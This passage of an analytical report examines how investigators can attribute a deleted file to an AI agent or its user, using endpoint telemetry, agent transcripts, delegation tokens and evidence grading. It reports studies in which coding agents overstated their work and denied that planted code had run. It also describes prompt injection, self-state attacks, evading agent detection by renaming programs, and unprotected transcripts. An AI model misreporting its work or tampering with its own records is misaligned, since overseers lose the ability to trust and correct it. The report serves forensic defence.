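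The method can also miss agents. If Claude deletes the lease by clicking in File Explorer without having read it, the deletion scores 50, just enough for the AI-mediated band. If the folder is also outside Claude's scope, the deletion scores 35, which puts it in the weak band, and Security Risk Advisors say that events in that band shouldn't notify anyone.

Neither of their two posts gives a measured error rate, so a score of 75 doesn't mean a 75% chance that the agent acted. To find out what the score means, somebody would have to record people and agents doing known tasks on the same computers, score the resulting events and count the mistakes. Until then, the direct bands are persuasive because their signals are specific, and the AI-mediated band is best used to find events that deserve a closer look.

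### Recognising agents by name

Lineage and scoring both depend on prior knowledge of the agent. Tracing PowerShell back to an unfamiliar program identifies an agent only if the investigator knows that the program is one. The signals in the points system are specific to Claude, so other agents need their own lists of program names, command-line markers and network addresses. Security Risk Advisors recommends checking Cowork's list every quarter because Anthropic keeps changing the product.

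Microsoft maintains a much longer list of agents for Defender. In May 2026, it announced that discovery of local agents on Windows would start with OpenClaw alone (Microsoft, 2026). By 2 June, according to Shteinberg, Defender could discover more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS, in preview. The number had reached 60 by Ignite in November and was growing to 65, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of a report in Dark Reading, a security news site.

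The result lists agents but doesn't record their actions. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders on Ana's laptop appears as one entry. Microsoft says the entry includes the agent's version, the related process, the user, when Defender first detected the agent, and whether it approves its own actions automatically. An investigator can learn from the entry that Claude Code was on the laptop and which process to look for, but still has to connect that process to the lease's deletion. Shteinberg says investigators can do this in Defender's search tool by comparing agent discoveries with process, file and network records.

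An inventory is more useful for deciding which agents may run. Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, describes a preview feature that marks a device as noncompliant if it has an unapproved agent, then blocks the device from company data. This reduces the number of unknown agents an investigator has to consider, but it only works for agents that Defender can recognise.

A system that recognizes agents by file name alone is easy to fool. *Windows 11 Is Collecting Data on Which Coding Agents and Developer Tools* (Li, November 2026) describes a Windows 11 component, MissionControlAggregator, that checks program names against a list including claude.exe, codex.exe, copilot.exe and cursor.exe. Xusheng Li, a security researcher, reports copying cmd.exe, the old Windows command prompt, naming the copy codex.exe and running it. The component recorded it as Codex. A real agent under an invented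 name would presumably escape the check.

A digital signature identifies a program's publisher and is harder to fake, but the points system doesn't use one. It awards 30 points for Anthropic's name based on the company name in the program's version information, which whoever builds the program can set to anything. Even a signature doesn't always identify an agent. An agent written in Python may run as python.exe, whose signature identifies Python's publisher, not the agent's. Defender's list also includes agents that are code editor extensions. For these, the program's name and signature may be the editor's, which are the same when a programmer uses the editor to write code by hand.

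### How much cooperation telemetry needs

Defender can observe some agents more closely, but only with their makers' help. Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, explains that Defender's runtime protection, which can block malicious activity, uses hooks. These are points where an agent's software passes information to another program. In early November the feature supported four products: Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. It worked only on computers that received test versions of Defender's updates, a condition that Microsoft's *Configure AI agent runtime protection* also lists.

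For an agent without hooks, Defender has a separate setting that inspects its network requests. This requires less cooperation, but it doesn't capture the agent's clicks in Word.

The argument that EDR needs nothing from the agent's maker is true of process lineage and ordinary file records, but not of the hooks, which give security teams their closest view of what the agent was doing. The maker can change or remove the hooks, and the information they provide comes from the agent's own software, so it isn't fully independent of the agent under investigation.

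### Speed and retries

Some companies propose to recognise agents by their behaviour. An agent can issue commands faster than anyone can type, and when a command fails, it often corrects the syntax and tries again almost at once. If these signs were reliable, investigators could identify agents that are not on any list.

Netwrix's *System logs* (2026) explains that speed and regularity don't distinguish agents, because a well-written script is just as fast and regular. The security-testing tool sqlmap, for example, tries one variation of an input after another until one works, which looks much like an agent correcting itself. Netwrix reports that security practitioners see no reliable way to tell agents from other automation by behaviour unless they can also see the chain of parent processes. Even that doesn't help if the agent's controlling software runs on another computer.

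Speed should be a better clue on Ana's laptop than in the cases Netwrix writes about, because the agent is being compared with an office worker rather than with intruders, who commonly use automated tools. Ana doesn't write 30 correct PowerShell commands in a minute. But her account also runs macros, installers and file-synchronisation software, and she can delete 400 files in a second by selecting a folder and pressing one key. Slow activity is even weaker evidence of a person, since an agent that has to study an image of the screen before each click, or wait for Ana's approval, may work no faster than she does.

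DTEX's *AI agent oversight with endpoint behavioral intelligence* is more optimistic. DTEX sells software for detecting threats from inside a company, and says its product can find agents from their behaviour without a list of program names and separate fully autonomous actions from those with a person involved. The product combines many signals, including application use, file access and prompts, which should work better than speed alone. But the paper gives no accuracy figure, so a buyer can't tell how often the product would mistake Ana for an agent.

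Netwrix also describes a case in which identifying the attacker took days despite plentiful evidence. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in to part of its systems. It used an AI model to reconstruct the timeline from more than 17,000 logged actions. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had carried out the attack with no human operator. Netwrix, which sells software that detects file changes, concludes that a company should first find out what changed, regardless of who changed it. This is sensible for the first hours after a break-in, but Ana's employer would still have to decide whether to hold her responsible for the lease.

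### Watching people to find agents

The strongest objection to telemetry concerns privacy. When an agent shares Ana's account and apps, the employer can find its actions only by collecting records of hers too. In the AI-mediated band, for example, the employer has to know which files Ana opened in Word, in which session and when, to score Claude's edit there.

The same objection applies outside the workplace to the component that Li found, because Microsoft rather than an employer would receive the data. The component uses launch records that Windows already produces to record whether each of nine coding agents, four command-line and five desktop, ran during a reporting period. It does the same for twelve broader categories of developer tools. It appears to discard the records of how long each program ran, and Li found no prompts or source code in the report. Even so, Li argues that a list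 of the agents and tools someone uses has significant privacy implications.

It is not known how many computers do this. The check for coding agents was already on in one of Li's virtual machines, but off in another installed from Microsoft's public disk image. Li concluded that Windows uploads the report unless the user has turned off optional diagnostic data. *Coding agent and developer tool records in Windows 11 diagnostic data* (2026) points out that Li's evidence shows the report waiting in the upload queue, but not leaving the computer.

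According to Cornelißen's *Windows 11 meldet Starts von Coding-Agenten* (2026), Microsoft had made no statement about the finding by 17 November. Eight days later, it still had not published what the records were for. Microsoft's general position is that users can turn off optional diagnostic data in Settings and their devices will work just as well and be just as secure. People who know about the setting can make that choice, but Li found it already on in a fresh installation of Windows 11 Home with the region set to the United States.

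Microsoft could also point out that it collects very little, since a yes-or-no mark is much less intrusive than a list of times and files. But the mark can't help an investigator attribute actions, because the component discards the details needed to do so. It might show that Codex ran on a computer during some period, but not that Codex deleted a lease. Behavioural methods such as DTEX's need even more detail.

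Work laptops are different, because employers commonly monitor them for security and can tell their staff so. But a company that extends this monitoring to find agents also gets a more detailed record of how its employees work, which it could use for other purposes. The company would need less of this monitoring if the agent had its own account and session. If Ana and the agent share an account, her employer has to record her own work in Word to find out which edits the agent made.

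## The view that the agent's own logs are the best record

Telemetry can show that Ana's agent started PowerShell and that PowerShell deleted the lease. Ordinary process and file records contain neither her request nor the model's interpretation of it. The agent's software handles both, because it sends Ana's message to the model, receives the reply and carries out any action the reply calls for. Supporters of the agent's own logs argue that only those logs can explain why the agent deleted the lease, because no other software on the laptop handles the request, the model's stated reasoning and the action together.

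The explanation matters to Ana because it could show whether she asked for the deletion or the model misjudged the file, and the Windows log cannot show this.

The agent's log can also cover actions that telemetry can't identify as the agent's. When an agent edits a lease by clicking in Word, its software has to issue each click and can log it. The log could distinguish the two edits that scored the same in the points system, since it should contain clicks at the time of Claude's edit and none at the time of Ana's. A deletion through a connector should appear in the log too. The employer wouldn't need to record what Ana does in Word by herself, although it may have to read her conversations with the agent instead.

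### What a session transcript holds

A session transcript is the file in which an agent's software saves a conversation and the actions taken during it. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, describe the format OpenClaw uses. Each line is a record with its own ID and a field for its parent record's ID, so an investigator can follow the conversation backwards.

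| Part of the transcript | What it contains | Use in the lease case |
|---|---|---|
| Session header | Session ID, creation time, working folder | Ties the file to one conversation |
| User message | Full text and time; for requests sent through Telegram, often the sender's name and account ID | What Ana asked for |
| Model message | Reply and, where the model's provider returns it, reasoning | How the model interpreted the request |
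| Tool call | Name of the tool, a call ID, and arguments such as the full command | What the agent tried to do |
| Tool result | The same call ID, output, time and an error mark; sometimes an exit code for shell commands | Whether the attempt worked |
| Compaction record | The point at which the software replaced earlier conversation with a summary | Whether the model still had Ana's exact words |

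Suppose the investigator searches the transcript for "lease.pdf" and finds it in a tool call that runs a PowerShell deletion command. The call ID leads to the result, where an exit code of 0 means the command reported no error. The model message that contains the tool call also contains any reasoning the provider returned. From that message, the investigator follows the parent IDs back to the last message from Ana.

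Claude Code keeps a similar file, a plain-text transcript. According to Anthropic's help page *claude directory*, it includes anything that passes through a tool, such as file contents, command output and pasted text. Apache SkyWalking, an open-source monitoring project, uses these transcripts as its main source on Claude Code because they store prompts, tool inputs and results in full, according to its *Claude Code Adapter* page.

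Some agents can export their records, so a company doesn't have to collect the files from each laptop. Spencer Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, lists five types of event that Claude Code and Cowork can export through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data. They include the user's prompt, the result of each tool call, and whether the user or an automatic rule approved the call. Exporting also helps with retention, since Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. If nobody notices for three months that the lease is missing, the local record explaining its deletion will probably be gone.

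### The forensic study of OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert published their study in April 2026 and have since revised it. They describe it as the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They carried out a series of actions with one version of OpenClaw on a virtual machine running Debian Linux, from installing it to making various requests. After each action they saved an image of the whole disk, then compared consecutive images to see which files the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They also read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data, and checked what they recovered against what they had typed.

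They sorted the evidence into five classes:

- **Reasoning:** whatever the provider returned of the model's thinking.
- **Identity and configuration:** the chosen model, the agent's instructions, its tools and its permissions.
- **Knowledge:** saved memories and notes about the user.
- **Communication:** messages, attachments and the channels through which they arrived.
- **Actions:** tool calls and their results, scheduled jobs, and work delegated to subagents, which are temporary helpers that the main agent starts.

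To link an action to a request, Gruber and Hilgert search back through the transcript for the action's origin, which may be a user message, a saved memory, a scheduled job or the model's own earlier reasoning. They point out that when an agent delegates work to a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as user messages. An investigator who opened only that file might think that Ana had ordered the deletion. They also note that the transcript can contain reasoning and tool details that OpenClaw never displayed to the user, so a line about deleting the lease doesn't prove that Ana knew of the plan.

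Gruber and Hilgert assess autonomy by placing each action in one of four categories: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. "Delete lease.pdf" would put the deletion in the first category. A clean-up that ran at night without a recent message from Ana would suggest that the agent initiated it, though an investigator should check who set up the schedule. Ana's request for a tidy folder was ambiguous, so the deletion would fall in the second category, but classifying it this way doesn't settle the disagreement over it. Gruber and Hilgert call attribution an interpretive activity.

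The agent's recorded reasoning is the weakest part of the evidence. OpenClaw saves what the model's provider sends, which for current Claude and Gemini models is a summary with an encrypted record of the rest. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one Gemini model insightful, but warn that the reasoning these models produce often omits what shaped their answers. OpenClaw also doesn't keep the exact text the model received before each decision, and the memory files that contributed to that text may have changed since.

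An investigator also cannot settle the matter by repeating the request. In the experiments, the same request for a reminder could lead OpenClaw to create a scheduled job or to edit a file of periodic tasks. If Ana's employer asked the agent to tidy a copy of the folder and the agent left the lease in place, that would prove very little about the original deletion.

Gruber and Hilgert examined one operating system and a selection of actions, left out main memory and network traffic, and did not test how long the evidence lasts. OpenClaw was also changing quickly. They compared their results with earlier research on AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents, in which researchers had recovered no structured record of tool calls. This suggests that the case for the agent's own log depends on which agent Ana used.

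### Elastic's collector for Cursor

A company can also build its own log through hooks like those Defender uses. Elastic's *13 million tool calls*, published in August 2026, describes how Elastic did this for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Elastic had given the agent to hundreds of developers and then realised it had no record of what the agent did.

Elastic wrote a script of about 280 lines that Cursor runs at 13 kinds of event. These cover the start and end of sessions and subagents, shell commands, calls to connectors, file reads, file edits, and the success or failure of any tool call. Each time, the script adds one line to a file on the laptop that records the user, computer, model, session, and command or file path. Elastic's endpoint software then sends the file to a central database. In the first two months after the rollout in May, Elastic collected more than 13 million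 events from over 1,100 machines. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one.

If Ana had used Cursor, her employer could search for "lease.pdf" and probably find the command that deleted it, but it would not find her request. Elastic chose to leave out prompts, model responses and file contents so it could assure its engineers that nobody was reading their code or conversations. Cursor's reference page, *Hooks*, lists events for the prompt, the response and the model's thinking, so another company could collect them.

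| What the collector misses | Why |
|---|---|
| Prompts, responses and reasoning | Elastic does not collect them |
| Edits by Tab, Cursor's inline completion feature | Cursor has separate hooks for Tab, and Elastic's configuration omits them |
| File changes inside a script that the agent runs | The hook receives the command and its output, not each file operation |
| Work under a personal Cursor login | Hooks that Cursor distributes from the cloud reach only the company's own accounts |
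| Actions while the script is broken | Cursor lets the action proceed by default, so the log simply lacks a line |
| Actions after someone removes the hooks | A developer with administrator rights can do this |

A company that wants its staff to accept the monitoring can reasonably leave out the prompts, but it then loses the main advantage claimed for the agent's log. Cursor's hooks may allow a compromise, because each one receives an ID that changes with every user message, and the location of the transcript if transcripts are on. A company could use the ID to identify commands that followed from the same message, and open the transcript only in a dispute.

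### When the audited program writes the audit

The main objection, raised by supporters of telemetry, is that the program under investigation writes the evidence. A transcript is reliable only if the agent's software writes the entry and nobody changes it afterwards.

The least reliable part of the agent's logs is the model's own account of its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogues false claims in such accounts, and 235 of them (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, the agent sent its changes to the wrong copy of a project and then reported that it was done.

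Some false reports concern security. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in folders where planted code could run in place of a software module. The code ran in 62 trials, and the agents mentioned the problem in only 13 of their final reports. In three of those 13, the agents denied that the code had run, although independent logs had recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times. An investigator should therefore give more weight to tool calls and their results than to an agent's final report.

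Even an accurate list of tool calls can be incomplete. If the agent runs a script, the transcript may show the command that started it but not which files it deleted. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) present a Linux monitor that marks any file an agent's process writes, then marks any process that later reads the file. In a controlled test, they used it to reconstruct a chain of events across several processes that was missing from the application's own trace. Such a monitor could help if an agent left a script in Downloads and Ana ran it the next morning. But a mark shows only a possible influence, since a program can read a file without acting on it.

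The transcript could also be changed, which is a more serious problem. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared agents with operating systems, using a checklist of 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks. They then ran 13 experiments on the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Every run began in a fresh container without internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model, which showed what the agent's software would permit regardless of what the model decided. In others, a real model chose the actions. The researchers judged the results by the state of the container rather than by the agent's output.

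Some agents keep their transcripts in files that their own tools can change. An operating system's kernel, the protected core that controls the machine, normally writes its audit trail where the audited program can't alter it. An agent's transcript usually lacks this protection when the agent runs under a user's account.

Li and colleagues tested whether protections existed, not how often an agent or an attacker would get around them, so their results don't show that agents routinely falsify their transcripts. The results also apply only to particular versions. But an unprotected transcript is least reliable when it matters most, such as when an attacker has taken over the agent or when Ana has a reason to edit the file herself. Cryptographic protection can make later changes detectable, but it can't supply an entry that the agent never wrote.

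### Matching a transcript to the system's log

Supporters of agent logs can reply that an investigator need not rely on those logs alone. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends comparing an agent's log with a record that the agent does not write. The investigator can then check whether each logged action happened and whether the log left anything out.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) automated part of this on Linux. The program reads the traffic between the agent and the model where it is unencrypted, and separately records kernel events. It links the two by process lineage, time, and matching details such as file names. The time window is only 100 to 500 milliseconds, which would be a problem for an agent that waits a minute for Ana's approval before acting. The average slowdown was 2.9%. The paper demonstrated the links in case studies but did not measure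 how often they were wrong.

An investigator can do the same comparison by hand. Here are example records for the deleted lease, assuming Ana's employer had turned on process auditing and file auditing for the folder.

| | Agent's transcript | Windows Security log |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tool call at 14:03:07; result at 14:03:09 | PowerShell starts at 14:03:07; deletion at 14:03:08 |
| Process | Shell command from the agent | powershell.exe, process ID 0x1f2c in both events; agent.exe started it |
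| File | Command to delete C:\Contracts\lease.pdf | DELETE access to C:\Contracts\lease.pdf |

The time, process and file in the transcript entry all match what Windows recorded, so the investigator can conclude that the agent's command deleted the lease and that Ana did not type it into her own PowerShell window. Anyone who invented the entry would have had to make it fit those separately recorded events.

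The match does not confirm Ana's request or the model's reasoning, because Windows has no record of either. This limit matters because the view's main attraction is that the transcript can explain the action. To check the request, the investigator needs a second copy of the conversation. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, notes that outside companies that host models may log requests and responses, and typically keep usage and billing records. If Ana sent the request through Telegram, her phone may also have a copy.

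Suppose the Windows log shows that a PowerShell process started by agent.exe deleted lease.pdf at 14:20:31, but the transcript has no tool call between 14:15 and 14:30. The investigator can conclude that a process started by the agent's software deleted the lease and that the transcript is incomplete. A script from an earlier command may still have been running, a subagent may have kept its own transcript, or the software may have failed to write the entry, so the gap does not show that someone tampered with the transcript.

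The next step is to search earlier tool calls for scripts and look for subagents' transcripts. OpenClaw also keeps a separate runtime log, and Gruber and Hilgert treat a tool call that appears there but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering. But OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, so the investigator would have to act quickly.

Zhao classifies claims about an agent as supported, contradicted or undecidable. The missing entry contradicts the claim that the transcript contains every deletion by the agent. The earlier match does not support that claim, because that would require a match for every deletion in the period, not just for one lease.

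A deletion can also appear in the transcript but not in the Windows log. If file auditing was on and the log is complete, the agent probably did not delete that file on the laptop, perhaps because the command failed or ran somewhere else. If auditing was off, as it normally is on Windows, the investigator can conclude nothing from the missing event.

Mediated actions are harder to match because the process is File Explorer or Word whether a person or an agent is in control, and a logged click may have screen coordinates instead of a file name. The investigator has to rely mainly on timing. A click and keystrokes from Claude just before Word saved the lease would be good evidence that Claude made the edit. Attributing the other edit to Ana is riskier because it depends on Claude's transcript having no entry for that moment, and the entry could be missing for any of the same reasons as the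 14:20 deletion.

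## The view that the record must show who stood behind the agent

Suppose Ana's employer has everything the first three views recommend. The agent has its own account, EDR software traces the lease's deletion to a PowerShell command, and the agent's transcript shows the same command at the same second. The employer knows that the agent deleted the lease, but not whether it was acting on Ana's instructions, its own judgement, a nightly clean-up task that a colleague scheduled months ago, or text that an outsider planted in one of the documents.

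Supporters of the fourth view therefore consider "the agent did it" an incomplete answer. Depending on the case, the employer needs to talk to Ana, change the agent's settings, cancel the schedule or look for an attacker. If the employer blames the agent and switches to another product, any planted text will still be in the folder for the next agent to read. Supporters therefore say the record should cover the whole chain, including the authority each party gave the next.

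The chain is harder to reconstruct when several companies' agents take part. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the customer ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the customer has to show which of the three agents departed from the request.

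### A token with two names

Online services can already record part of this chain using OAuth, the standard that lets an app use someone's calendar or files without knowing their password. With each request, the app sends a token, a signed statement of what it may do.

The token can name one party or two. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent uses Ana's access as if it were Ana, and the service logs its request as hers. Under delegation, the token identifies both Ana and the agent. South puts the person in the "sub" (subject) claim and the agent in the "act" (actor) claim, a claim being one of the statements inside the token. Here is an invented example for an agent working in an online document store:

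```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "document-store",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "ana-desktop-agent" },
  "scope": "files.read files.delete",
  "exp": 1794927600
}
```

The company's login service (iss) issued this token for use at the document store (aud). It allows ana-desktop-agent to read and delete files on Ana's behalf until the expiry time (exp). The login service signs the token, so the agent can't replace Ana's name with someone else's. If the store copies both Ana's name and the agent's into its log, the log contains a delegation record for each deletion.

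Agents also pass work to other agents. An act claim can contain another act claim, so the token can list both a subagent and the agent that started it. South recommends narrowing the permissions each time work is passed on. If the main agent gives a subagent a read-only token and the store enforces that limit, the employer can conclude that nobody used that token to delete the lease.

The format for recording an agent and the person behind it isn't settled. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample token puts the agent in the "sub" claim and the person in a separate list, though they describe their field names as placeholders. An investigator comparing logs from two services could find Ana under "sub" in one and her agent under "sub" in the other.

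The token shows only that Ana's agent had permission to delete files, which she may have granted weeks earlier. It doesn't show whether she asked for this deletion, because the token would be identical if the agent had followed instructions planted in text it read.

### What a local file event leaves out

The OAuth token is useful only where a service checks it. When the agent deletes C:\Contracts\lease.pdf on the laptop, Windows checks its own kind of access token, which is a different object despite the name and doesn't record that one party is acting for another. Event 4663, the file-access record, can list only one subject.

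| Question | Document store's log, if it keeps both names | Event 4663, shared account | Event 4663, separate agent account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the authority? | ana | ana, though only as the account in use | No field |
| Who used it? | ana-desktop-agent | No field for the agent | agent01 |
| What did the authority cover? | Reading and deleting files | Only the right used, DELETE | Only the right used, DELETE |
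| When did it expire? | At the token's expiry time | No field | No field |

Giving the agent a separate account changes the name in the subject field, but the field still holds only one name, so it can't identify both the agent and the person behind it. An Entra identity for the agent would have the same limitation if Windows wrote it to that field. Linux comes closer to recording both, because its login UID continues to identify the person who logged in, even after a switch to another account.

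Kühlewind and Birkholz would treat the file system and the shell as tools that check the agent's authority themselves. Each tool would record the request as it received it, rather than as the agent reported it. This would close the gap in the table, but Windows would have to accept proof of delegation along with a request to delete a file, a much bigger change than adding a field to a log. A company could get part of the benefit sooner if the agent's software saved the delegation record together with the process ID and start time of each command. An investigator could then match that record to the Windows events.

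Neither approach works well for mediated actions. According to South, agents that operate a screen effectively impersonate the user, because they bypass the points where a service would request a token. If the agent deletes the lease in a browser where Ana is already signed in, the document store receives a request from Ana's session. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would let an agent sign its web requests so a site could recognise the company behind it. The signature covers web traffic, so it would not help with a click in Word or File Explorer.

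### The AUDIT proposal

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth and other internet standards, has begun to discuss the rest of the chain. Its OAuth group held online meetings in September 2026 on whether old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, warns that a proposal's place on the agenda doesn't mean the group has accepted it.

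A separate effort, AUDIT, deals with the record itself. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session intended to lead to a working group. Kühlewind argued that system logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened, but no common format connects a user's intent to the permissions and actions that followed. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Kühlewind, of Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, published a revised architecture on 7 September, and AUDIT got a session at IETF 127, the organisation's meeting in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November.

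The architecture has four kinds of record. In the lease case, an interaction record would contain Ana's request for a tidy folder, and a delegation record would contain any authority the agent passed to a subagent. An action record would describe the deletion. An authorisation transition record would show any change in the agent's permissions, such as Ana's approval of deletions. Each participant records its own part, and all the records contain the same trace ID, so an investigator can assemble them. Each record also refers to the one before it, so the employer could trace the deletion back to the request.

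The work was still at an early stage, and the architecture is an individual draft, not a standard. The IETF agenda described the November session as "not a working group meeting" and ruled out presentations of draft solutions. The longest slot, half an hour, was for open discussion of a possible group's scope and charter. The three use cases on the agenda were end users, companies that set up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. None was specifically about local files on a desktop.

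Kühlewind and Birkholz also list problems the architecture doesn't solve. A service may refuse to record what happened on its side, the operators of all the parts may collude, and the model may not behave as its user wants.

### Identifying the agent can identify its user

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), Heather Flanagan, a digital identity consultant who followed the November meetings, argues that the more of the chain a record contains, the more it reveals about the person at the start of it. Even if an agent's identifier doesn't name its user, several services that see the same identifier, or exchange enough information to trust the agent, may be able to combine what they know and work out who the user is.

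They could also learn more than they would from ordinary browsing. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline sites with knowing what that person told an agent, which might be to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. An audit record that preserves intent would include these details.

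Flanagan accepts that there are good reasons to identify agents, including settling liability when one exceeds its instructions. The disagreement is about who needs which facts. A service can verify that an agent is authorized to do something without identifying who authorized it. In Ana's case, the document store needs to verify that the agent is allowed to delete the file, and only her employer needs to be able to connect the agent to her.

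The AUDIT draft proposes similar measures. A trace ID could be encrypted so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or the agent could use a different identifier with each service. A public log could hold a hash (a short code calculated from the conversation) while the text is stored elsewhere. These measures would make it harder for outside companies to build a profile of Ana, but would do little to limit what her employer learns, because her employer is the auditor.

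### Instructions from someone outside the chain

A delegation record lists everyone who handed over authority. Prompt injection is an attribution problem because the outsider who supplies the instruction never handed over any, so the record omits them. Here the agent used Ana's authority to follow an instruction from a stranger who had no account on the laptop and no name in any token. Since the 1980s, security researchers have called this kind of situation a confused deputy, in which a program uses its legitimate powers for somebody who has none.

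The AUDIT records could even make the wrong explanation look well documented. If a planted sentence causes the deletion during the tidying job, the action record would presumably still refer back to Ana's request, since that started the job. The chain would be accurate, but it would leave out the most important person, the one who planted the sentence.

The operating system might fill this gap, since it can record that the agent read a document shortly before it acted. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Linux. It studied changes to "self-state", the saved memory, instructions and settings that shape an agent's later behaviour. An attacker who gets an agent to alter these files can influence it long after the original document is gone. The agent also has to update some of the same files in normal use, so a harmful change may look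 routine.

The researchers built a small agent modelled on OpenClaw, ran it under its own unprivileged account, and recorded its activity with five monitoring tools at once. They took 21 runs in which planted content had led the agent to make a lasting change to its own files. They compared each with a clean run of the same task.

| What the records showed | Induced change | Matched clean run |
|---|---|---|
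| Which file the agent changed | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| That the agent's processes made the change | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| A link from reading the source file to making the change, where there was a source file | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Source content that did not arrive as a file | 8 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

The operating system attributed every change to the agent, so attribution didn't separate the induced changes from the ordinary ones. Linking reads to writes didn't help either, because an agent doing its job properly also reads a document and then writes something. In the other eight pairs, the content came in through a user's message or the network, so the system had no file to connect to the change.

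This result is a problem for the view that each agent should have its own account. Chen and colleagues gave their agent its own account and collected far more data than a normal desktop does, but the record still traced actions only as far as the agent. The study was small, however, and used one simplified agent. It deliberately examined successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Chen and colleagues expect the basic difficulty to carry over to macOS and Windows, but not the exact figures.

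They also tested standard detection tools on a larger set of 55 attacks and 60 ordinary runs. AIDE, which compares files before and after, flagged 52 of the attacks. It also flagged 32 ordinary runs, all the ones in which the agent had legitimately changed its own files. A small decision-tree model raised only three false alarms, but it could assess just 23 of the attacks and caught 15 of those.

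Chen and colleagues suggest requiring separate authorisation for changes to the agent's memory or instructions. For example, a trusted program, rather than the agent, could write the changes to the files. An investigator would then have a record of who or what authorised each change. But if Ana gave the authorisation, the employer would have to ask what she knew at the time.

### Grades of evidence in HANSARD

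*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, August 2026) presents a design for investigating harm by groups of agents when "the record is produced by the suspects". The design would collect evidence outside the agents' control whenever an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates work. It would keep a model's explanation of its own behaviour but not count it as evidence of a cause, which discounts much of what supporters of the agent's own logs value in a transcript.

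HANSARD limits what an investigator may conclude to what the evidence can support. There are four grades:

- **E0:** a story pieced together from events that seem related. It can suggest what to look into, but it isn't evidence.
- **E1:** a sealed record from one independent recorder, with proof that nobody changed it or removed entries. It supports a description of what the record contains.
- **E2:** the same record, plus tests of what would have happened otherwise. It supports a claim about cause.
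- **E3:** the same again, with confirmation from independent recorders under separate control. Only this grade allows a finding to name the person or organisation behind the agent.

The tests for E2 work by replay. The system saves the model's version and settings and every response from its tools, so that an investigator can run the job again with one event taken out. The effect of an event X is

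v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm without X)

where both probabilities come from repeated replays. Suppose the agent deletes the lease in 98 of 100 replays with the planted sentence in place, and in 3 of 100 without it. The effect is 0.95. HANSARD counts the sentence as a cause if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.9 here, is above a threshold that the investigator has to declare.

This can fail when agents back each other up. If two subagents are both clearing the folder and either would have deleted the lease, removing one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero. Sardianos and colleagues worry that someone could arrange this on purpose, and call it attribution laundering. To detect it, they compare the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of the effects of removing each one:

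ρ = (v(all) − sum of v(each)) / v(all)

With two interchangeable subagents, v(all) is 1 and the sum is 0, so ρ is 1, meaning the combination caused the harm although neither subagent was decisive. The investigator can then keep one subagent's actions as they actually happened and remove the other subagent. If the lease then survives, the removed subagent counts as a cause.

HANSARD was untested when its creators published it. They call it "an architecture, not a system", and say that the ρ measure is uncalibrated and that the cost of running HANSARD is unknown. Replay is probably the biggest obstacle for an agent like Ana's. Many desktop agents use a model on another company's servers, and that company may change the model without notice. Sardianos and colleagues say that an investigator should withhold grade E2 if a valid replay isn't possible.

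The company also has to set up sealed recording before anything goes wrong. Without it, every finding stays at E0, however careful the investigation. This seems too strict for an ordinary office mistake. When the agent's transcript and the Windows log agree on the time, process and file, as they did for the lease, the employer has good evidence that the agent's command deleted the file. HANSARD would call that conclusion a hypothesis, because it assumes that the agents, or some of the people who run the logs, may be trying to defeat the investigation.

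### What one click proves

Now suppose the agent stops before deleting anything. A box appears with the question "Delete 14 files from Contracts?", and Ana clicks Allow. The lease is one of the 14 files. Her approval looks like what supporters of this view want, a record that connects a person to the action. Under HANSARD's grades, it would support the following conclusions.

| Grade | What the employer would have | What it could conclude |
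|---|---|---|
| E0 | The agent's ordinary log, with an approval followed by a deletion | Ana may have approved the deletion, so it should ask her |
| E1 | A sealed record of both events | The record contains an approval from Ana's session and then the deletion |
| E2 | Replays in which the lease survives if nobody clicks Allow | The approval was a cause of the deletion |
| E3 | Confirmation from a recorder that someone else controls | A finding that the approval was a cause may name Ana |

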